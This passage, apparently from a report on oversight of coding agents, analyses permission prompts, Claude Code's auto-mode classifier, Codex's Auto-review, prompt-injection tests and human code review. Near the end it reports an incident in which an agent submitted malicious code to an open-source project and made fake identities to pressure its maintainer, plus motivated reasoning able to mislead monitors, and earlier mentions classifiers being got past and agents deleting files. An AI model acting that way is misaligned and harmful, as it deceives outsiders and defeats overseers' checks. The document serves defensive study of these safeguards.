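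Salerno and colleagues connect this to older research on security warnings. People who repeatedly see the same kind of warning give it less attention, an effect called habituation. In studies of Android phones, users gave limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own behavior, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower than its figures.

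In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do, an average approval rate understates the care people take over risky actions. Anthropic's experiment suggests that people take less care in practice than they report, since most testers approved the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous.

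Even a careful user can't judge some requests from the prompt alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (a few cases involved both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Reports of damage exclude cases in which a user read the prompt and refused, so the study is better evidence of how review fails than of how often it fails.

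### Users who turn approvals off

Many users no longer answer the requests. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive, such as one that allows any Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode.

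The habit grows with experience. In Anthropic's autonomy study, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

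Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The numbers fit that interpretation, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others at the start. The interruptions also seem to be mostly about steering the work. The most common reason was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Interrupting the agent after it has deleted a file does not prevent the loss.

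In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said this happened most often when full access was on and neither the sandbox nor the reviewing agent was in use. The model had mistakenly deleted the wrong folder.

So for a large share of users, the realistic alternative to a reviewing model is no reviewer. Claude Code now makes it easy to switch to auto mode. Since version 2.1.247, a prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve the command and make the switch, according to Anthropic's documentation.

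### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first gives a one-word verdict on the action, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If the filter flags it, the model receives the same material again, with a new final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. The filter clears most actions, so the slow reasoning runs only occasionally. When Anthropic published its first results, both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

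The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's commentary, because the agent could use it to argue that a deletion is safe or that the user has implicitly agreed to it. The harness also removes tool output, which could contain instructions planted by an attacker.

Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of input. Adding the commentary and the tool output made it worse at catching overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. A drawback of the arrangement Anthropic chose is that if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

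Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary calls blocked (10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The filter alone would have blocked about 850 of the ordinary calls, and the reasoning stage let all but about 40 of those through. It also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, raising the number of missed synthetic leaks from 18 to 57. Anthropic accepted the additional misses because people would go back to bypassPermissions if the reviewer blocked one ordinary call in twelve.

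### How much 52 cases can show

The 17% is the most informative of these figures, because it comes from things that agents really tried to do. It is also the shakiest. Seventeen per cent of 52 is nine missed actions, and one more or one fewer would move the rate by almost two percentage points. The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out which true rates are compatible with a small sample:

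$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, 9/52, $n$ is 52, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 0.196 ± 0.102, so the classifier might miss roughly 9% to 30% of such actions. For the 1,000 synthetic leaks, the same formula gives a much narrower range of 4.4% to 7.3%.

The interval allows only for chance. Anthropic found the 52 cases in sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the filter and choose what the classifier receives. A system usually scores better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones.

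In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a force push or a deletion, but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission for a force push that the user never mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

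Anthropic says that whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the user would do otherwise. It is a large improvement for someone who skips permission checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every request carefully. The later experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people keep reading that carefully for a whole session.

### Newer results and outside tests

Since March, Anthropic has given the classifier more information about the project it protects. It did this after having the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the updated classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, which is good evidence that the changes helped with unfamiliar cases. Its miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%, but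 this doesn't replace the 17% figure because the attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes.

Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's grading of flagged sessions from May and June. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that scored at least 7 for harm and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval on may have been doing different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

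*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test, found far worse results. It used 128 prompts for infrastructure work in which the user's aim was clear but the exact targets, the reach or the risk was not. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because edits inside the project, which made up 93 of the actions, skip the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

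Ji and colleagues say that their workload differs from Anthropic's and that the results don't contradict each other. Both sets of results show the same weak point, since Anthropic's misses came from requests that only partly covered an action, and Ji and colleagues' test consists entirely of such requests. The test dates from April, before the changes that followed Apollo's attacks. Its rates describe how auto mode handles vague instructions, which users do write, rather than how it performs in a normal week of programming.

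Besides consent, a reviewer can misjudge what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that a command's text may not reveal its effect. The same command can delete only old build files in one project but also delete the source code in another, because of that project's settings. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

Their system, Caper, therefore runs each command first and judges it afterwards:

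1. Caper saves a copy of the isolated container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record of what happened into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and secrets the command read.
4. A reviewing model compares the report with the user's task.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

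On 682 tasks designed to lead an agent into harm, 6.7% ended badly with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. On 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a program started by a command, the rates were 7.8% with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks.

Auto mode was among the six, but Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on an OpenAI model, so the figures measure Anthropic's procedure and not the classifier that customers use. They also built both Caper and the set of tasks with hidden harm. Caper can't cover everything on a sensitive list. It can restore a container, but it can't bring back a cloud server or recall a message, so a deployment still needs someone to judge such actions beforehand.

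### OpenAI's Auto-review

According to OpenAI's manual, Codex's reviewing agent, Auto-review, receives a condensed transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and tool calls with their output. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, it sees tool output, which lets it check where a job name came from but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

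In the snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer denied seven of 720 requests. After four of the denials, the agent continued with a safer approach, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 240 times as often, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim of roughly 200 times.

The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests from OpenAI's own staff in March 2026. Users had approved all of these requests, so the figure measures how often the reviewer agreed with users. If some users approved requests without reading them, a few of the reviewer's refusals may have been right.

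For dangerous actions, Trębacz and colleagues relied on synthetic cases, because real traffic contains too few.

| Test | Recall |
| :--- | :--- |
| Overeager actions: unintended data transfer, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running hostile code, leaking secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| A hard set of whole sessions, in which refusing any one action counts as a catch | 96.1% |

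The prompt-injection figure falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed these because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. They don't state how many cases each test contained, so we can't calculate an interval like the one for Anthropic's 17%. The reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, and stronger models did better in the same tests.

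### Why the two companies' figures don't give a ranking

OpenAI's 90.3% recall for overeager actions can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 83%, because each company wrote its own test, and Anthropic used real incidents while OpenAI used invented ones. Anthropic's test had 52 cases, and the uncertainty from that sample size alone puts its recall anywhere from about 70% to 91%, a range that includes OpenAI's figure.

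The false-alarm rates aren't comparable either. Anthropic blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. OpenAI refused 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox, but only 0.07% of all actions, because most actions never reached the reviewer. Widening the sandbox would change OpenAI's percentages even if the reviewer's judgment stayed the same.

One test ran the same attacks against both products. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026.

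| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
| :--- | :--- |
| Recent Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, bypassPermissions | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack with no reviewer present, so this test provides very little evidence about how well Anthropic's classifier works. It provides more about OpenAI's Auto-review, since the attack success rate with it was less than a third of the rate without it. The attackers had tuned their scenarios against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published. The ten attempts at each scenario also aren't independent tests. If all ten always had the same outcome, zero successes in 72 scenarios would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

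Willison accepted in August that auto mode beats asking people to approve action after action, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asked for more independent confirmation. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode later that month in three of five, three of five and four of five runs of his attacks. Those samples are too small to estimate how often such attacks succeed, but they show that the rate isn't zero.

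Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers at OpenAI misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to give deterministic guarantees. OpenAI's manual presents Auto-review as a supplement to a well-designed sandbox and monitoring.

### After a refusal

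If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls, and the blocks fall at random, a session of 200 calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. Ending the session at each block would keep many long tasks from finishing, so both products let the agent try a safer way first and intervene only after repeated denials.

At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution on its own after more than half of denials. But what an agent tries after a setback can also be dangerous. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

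Users can overrule the reviewer within limits. In Codex, a user can approve a recently denied action for one retry. According to OpenAI, the approval covers only that exact action, and the retry goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't allow users to authorize that kind of action. Claude Code's hard-deny rules are similarly strict, so someone who wants to send data outside the company has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

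When a user clicks "deny", they may be rejecting one action or the whole approach, and the agent may have to guess which. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems distinguish between the two. Codex's reviewer makes its own refusals clear by telling the agent not to pursue the same result by other means.

### Logs and override rates

A team that lets a model approve actions can check some of its decisions afterwards in logs. OpenAI lets companies export Codex's logs of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked or allowed network requests. OpenAI's own security staff use these logs when monitoring software reports something odd on an employee's machine. Ordinary security logs record that a process started or a file changed, and Codex's logs add what the user had asked for. A separate AI agent reads both kinds of log and suggests whether the event was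 expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something that needs investigation. The security team then reviews the agent's analysis.

In production, Trębacz and colleagues track how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how many requests the reviewer approves and rejects, how much delay the reviewer adds, which commands it flags most, and how often users override it. The override rate comes closest to a running count of false positives, since people mostly override refusals they consider wrong, but its reliability depends on their judgment. OpenAI also suggests having Codex analyse the stored review transcripts before anyone changes the policy.

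At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one refusal. Anthropic offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing people down, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those refusals were correct.

Dangerous actions that the reviewer approved are rare, and they are the hardest errors to find in a log because they look like any other approval until something breaks. At OpenAI's rate of seven denials per 10,000 actions, a team would need about 74,000 actions to collect 52 refusals, and those would all be cases the reviewer caught. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came instead from employees' own refusals and from problems that someone flagged later. Where there are too few such records, both companies have measured recall by giving the reviewer dangerous requests that the companies wrote.

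## Review of agents' changes before they are merged

Most edits that a coding agent makes without approval stay in one developer's copy of the project until someone merges them into the shared code, so the pull request is a second chance to stop them. The server that hosts the code enforces the merge rules, so they apply regardless of the developer's agent, permission mode or allow rules.

### Different reviewers for different files

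On GitHub, an administrator can protect a branch, usually the main one. GitHub then blocks pull requests from being merged into it until they meet conditions such as having one or two approvals and passing automated tests. A file named CODEOWNERS can make the required approvals depend on which files a pull request changes. Each line pairs a path with the people or team who own it, and if the administrator requires code-owner review, a change to that path needs approval from one of its owners.

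Suppose an agent fixes a login bug in a JavaScript project. Along the way it updates an indirect dependency, which changes the lockfile, and edits a workflow file so that the tests run on a newer version of Node. The project's CODEOWNERS file might read:

```
*                      @example/web-team
/package-lock.json     @example/dependency-team
/.github/workflows/    @example/platform-team
```

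If several lines match a file, the last one applies, so the general rule comes first. This pull request needs three approvals.

| Changed file | Who has to approve | What they would look for |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| src/login.js | The web team | Whether the fix is right and the login still refuses the wrong people |
| package-lock.json | The dependency team | Whether these are the intended packages, from the usual registry, at acceptable versions |
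| .github/workflows/test.yml | The platform team | Whether the pipeline runs new commands or gains access to secrets |

With only the first line, anyone on the web team could clear all three files after checking the bug fix.

The lockfile is the hardest of the three to read, since one update can change hundreds of lines. GitHub's dependency review lists the packages and versions that a pull request adds, removes or changes. A team can make it a required check, which fails if a new version has a known vulnerability above a chosen severity. The check relies on a list of known vulnerabilities, so it can't flag a malicious release that nobody has reported yet.

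GitHub takes the list of owners from the branch that would receive the change, so editing the list in a pull request doesn't change who reviews that pull request. An agent often answers a reviewer's comment by pushing another commit, so earlier approvals may not cover the latest code. GitHub has a setting that cancels those approvals when new commits are pushed, and teams that use agents have more reason than most to turn it on.

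Path rules work well for workflow files and less well for ordinary source code. A new button and a new password check may sit in the same folder and go to the same team, so someone has to look at the change itself to tell them apart.

### Routing changes by predicted risk

In 2022, Meta required a review of every change to its code (Meta, 2022). It now merges many changes that no person has read first. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to growth in the amount of code. Within a year, the average change by a person grew by 105.9% in lines of code, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, with coding agents responsible for more than 80% of that rise. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

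Meta uses its Diff Risk Score to decide which changes can skip human review. The score estimates how likely a diff (Meta's name for a proposed change) is to cause a production incident, meaning a serious fault in the live service. Meta built it by further training a Llama language model on the company's own past changes, and then on examples labelled by whether they had caused an incident. The score for a new change is the probability the model gives to the incident label.

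*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* (2025), an early study of the score, uses random blocking as a baseline. If all incidents come from code changes, blocking a random 10% of changes would catch 10% of incidents. In a talk on the same work, Abreu said that generative language models did better than logistic regression and older language models. Adams and colleagues give an example of the score's current performance, in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. That is six times better than chance, but the unflagged 90% would still cause 40% of the incidents.

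Meta first used the score to loosen code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping week when some teams stopped all changes. During one partner event in 2024, it merged more than 10,000 low-risk changes that a freeze would have held back, and reported minimal production impact. It has since used the score to give the riskiest changes more review and the safest ones less.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Meta on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. The trial added an extra reviewer, chosen automatically for knowing the code, and a warning when an author tried to merge without resolving the risk. The author could dismiss the warning by giving a reason. Reviewers wrote 6.18% more comments, authors abandoned 13.09% more changes, and 9.56% more changes ended below the high-risk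 threshold. Handling time rose by only 0.45%.

The random assignment makes this better evidence than most studies of code review, but Paraspatki and colleagues didn't measure whether fewer incidents followed. The improvement they found was a lower final score, which the model itself produced. Code authors knew the system had flagged their changes, so some of the improvement may come from the warning rather than the extra reviewer. In a second trial, a better method of choosing that reviewer led the person chosen to comment and approve more often, but the final scores didn't change significantly.

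A system named RADAR reviews low-risk changes and merges those that pass. The checks a change must pass depend on who or what wrote it.

| Author of the change | Requirements for merging without a person's review |
| :--- | :--- |
| A program that makes a fixed, mechanical edit | Meta approves the program once and doesn't review each change |
| A program that uses a language model | Each change passes the risk score and a reviewing model |
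| Meta's coding agent, following a saved set of instructions (a runbook) | The same, and the runbook has caused no incidents in 60 days, has few reverts and rejections, and stays within a daily limit |
| A person | The author has enough experience, the change avoids excluded code, and it passes the risk score and other checks |

The reviewing model accepts a change only if it is at least 8 out of 10 confident and every part falls into a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests. It sends the change to a person if there is any sign of a bug or a security problem. Meta also keeps lists of what may never skip review. For changes written by people, the lists cover open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting law, and certain file paths. Runbooks that target sensitive areas can't skip review either. The same applies to runbooks with "test" in their names, because Meta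 doesn't want an agent to alter the test system unsupervised.

The thresholds are looser for the agent than for people. By default, a person's change qualifies only if its score is among the lowest 5%, while a runbook's can be in the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% if the runbook has a strong record. This makes sense if a runbook does one narrow job thousands of times, because its past changes are a good guide to the next one. The same reasoning wouldn't justify looser thresholds for an agent that takes on a different task each time.

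By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Teams reverted them a third as often as other changes, and they caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Those ratios mostly show that Meta selected safe changes, which would have caused few incidents with any reviewer. They don't show that the model reviews as well as a person would. RADAR also cut the median review time by 35%. (The paper's other figure, a reduction of "over 330%" in the time to close a change, can't be literally right, since no duration can fall by more than 100%.)

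*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes work on the same problem at Amazon Prime Video, which has to manage code deployments during live events.

### Agents' security changes on GitHub

The evidence from open-source projects comes from how maintainers treat agents' pull requests. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests meant to improve security, for example by fixing a vulnerability or correcting a login check. They ran a keyword search on the 33,596 agent pull requests that Singla and colleagues used to study dependencies, and found 2,598 candidates. Two researchers with security experience confirmed 1,293 of these, 3.85% of the whole collection.

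Maintainers merged 61.5% of closed security pull requests, compared with 77.3% of other closed pull requests. The median time from opening to closing was 3.92 hours for security changes and 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for the rest. Security changes also received more comments, averaging 2.5 compared with 1.0. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers examine agents' security changes more closely than their other changes.

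Pull request size explains much of the difference in merge rates. Siddiq and colleagues divided the pull requests into three groups by description length, the only measure of size available for all of them.

| Length of description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Under 36 words | 86.4% of 125 | 84.6% of 10,175 |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% of 153 | 84.1% of 11,220 |
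| Over 69 words | 53.4% of 852 | 60.2% of 8,759 |

Three quarters of the security changes are in the longest group, where merge rates are low for every kind of change. If maintainers had merged security changes at the same rate as other changes of similar length, the overall rate would have been

$$\frac{125 \times 84.6\% + 153 \times 84.1\% + 852 \times 60.2\%}{1{,}130} \approx 66.1\%$$

So about 11 of the 16 percentage points go with length, and fewer than five remain.

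The effect of description length may partly reflect which agent wrote the change. Codex wrote most of the collection, and its security pull requests had a median description of 42 words, against 421 for Claude Code. Maintainers merged about 86% of Codex's changes, whether or not they concerned security. Only 1.3% of Codex's pull requests concerned security, so the overall comparison between security and other changes is partly a comparison between Codex and the other agents. Cursor's security changes were merged slightly more often than its other changes. Claude Code had the widest gap, with 58.6% of security changes merged against 73.6% of the others, but it had only about 67 security pull requests.

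Maintainers also merge people's security changes slightly less often than their other work. In projects where agents had submitted security changes, maintainers merged 79.2% of 634 security pull requests by people and 83.5% of their other pull requests. Siddiq and colleagues compare this gap of 4.3 points with the agents' 15.8 and infer that reviewers are particularly wary of agents' security work. Adjusting for size brings the agents' gap much closer to the human one, though the human gap is unadjusted. The evidence for extra wariness is therefore weaker than it appears from the unadjusted gaps. It is strongest for long pull requests, where security changes took a median of 16.5 hours to close, compared with 5.7 hours for other changes.

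None of this measures whether the merged code was good. When a pull request is open for only seven minutes, anyone other than the developer who prompted the agent has little time to read the change. A rejection doesn't prove that the code was bad either, since a maintainer may not want the feature. Siddiq and colleagues also tried to predict rejections from a pull request's title and description. The model that caught the most rejections found 85% of them, but only 52% of the pull requests it flagged had been rejected.

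Merge rates also depend on which projects a study includes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 popular Python projects, up to November 2025. Maintainers merged 38% of Devin's pull requests and 54% of Cursor's. In the collection that Siddiq and colleagues used, which spans several languages, the rates for ordinary changes were 56% for Devin and 75% for Cursor.

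Mazloomzadeh and colleagues come closer to measuring quality. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people and looked for commits that introduced bugs. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about the code that maintainers merge, but it doesn't cover the changes they reject. The researchers also find that agents mostly do repetitive, well-defined tasks, which probably carry less risk than the work people do themselves. Studies like this can also count only the bugs that someone has found.

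### When output doubles

Reviewers have to cope with the number of changes as well as their content. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, but the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

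The people in this study reviewed more pull requests than before, although the share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The number of pull requests doubled, so for every 100 at the start, the number people reviewed rose from 89 to 136, an increase of about half. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 64, almost six times as many. Late in the study, the company began to send changes through AI review and automatic approval. The study concludes that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers rather than by reviewing faster.

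AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review. They waited longer for review and drew more comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. The share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise, which suggests that quality didn't drop in ways the company noticed. However, developers revert a change after they see a problem, so the revert rate can't rule out undiscovered flaws, and security flaws often go unnoticed for a long time.

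Public standards still call for human review. SLSA, the supply-chain standard that grades provenance records, also has four levels for source code. The first requires version control, and the second adds a preserved history with a record of how each revision was made. The third requires the organisation to enforce its own rules for protected branches by technical means. The fourth requires two trusted people to agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. A reviewing model doesn't count as one of them, so a company that merges a third of its pull requests without a human reviewer doesn't meet that level.

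Agents make it harder to check that two people were involved in a change. If an agent opens a pull request from its own account and the developer who prompted it gives the only approval, the server may record an author and a reviewer even though only one person was involved.

OpenSSF's guide for AI code assistants mainly covers what to write in an assistant's instructions. Under the guide, the developer is responsible for code that the assistant produces, and that code should get the same review and testing as any other. The guide doesn't specify a number of reviewers.

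### A malicious change to someone else's project

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, so a maintainer may receive pull requests from a stranger's agent. The maintainer does not control that agent's harness, permission rules or sandbox, so the project's own review is the only check the maintainer can rely on.

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, AI agents took action against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the agents were given a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network, which AISI ran 122 times with several models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Agents acted outside the test in ten of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.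 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer recognised that the code was malicious and refused. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm.

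AISI concluded that the agent did this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or explicitly forbidden it from doing so. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity only afterwards. In several cases, according to the institute, the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". AISI is now restricting internet access in these tests and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

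The conditions were very different from ordinary programming, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the behaviour was a one-off by putting eight models through 100 simulated challenges. Each challenge began with a record of failed attempts, and no action reached the real internet. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

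| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

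In simulated replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 often asserted on poor grounds that the maintainer was part of the simulation. It also went ahead with the attack in situations where, when asked separately, it said the attack would harm a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and warn that it can mislead a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, because the reasoning makes the action look acceptable. This risk supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's commentary from auto mode's classifier. The maintainer in July never saw Mythos 5's reasoning and rejected the change based on the code and the messages around it.
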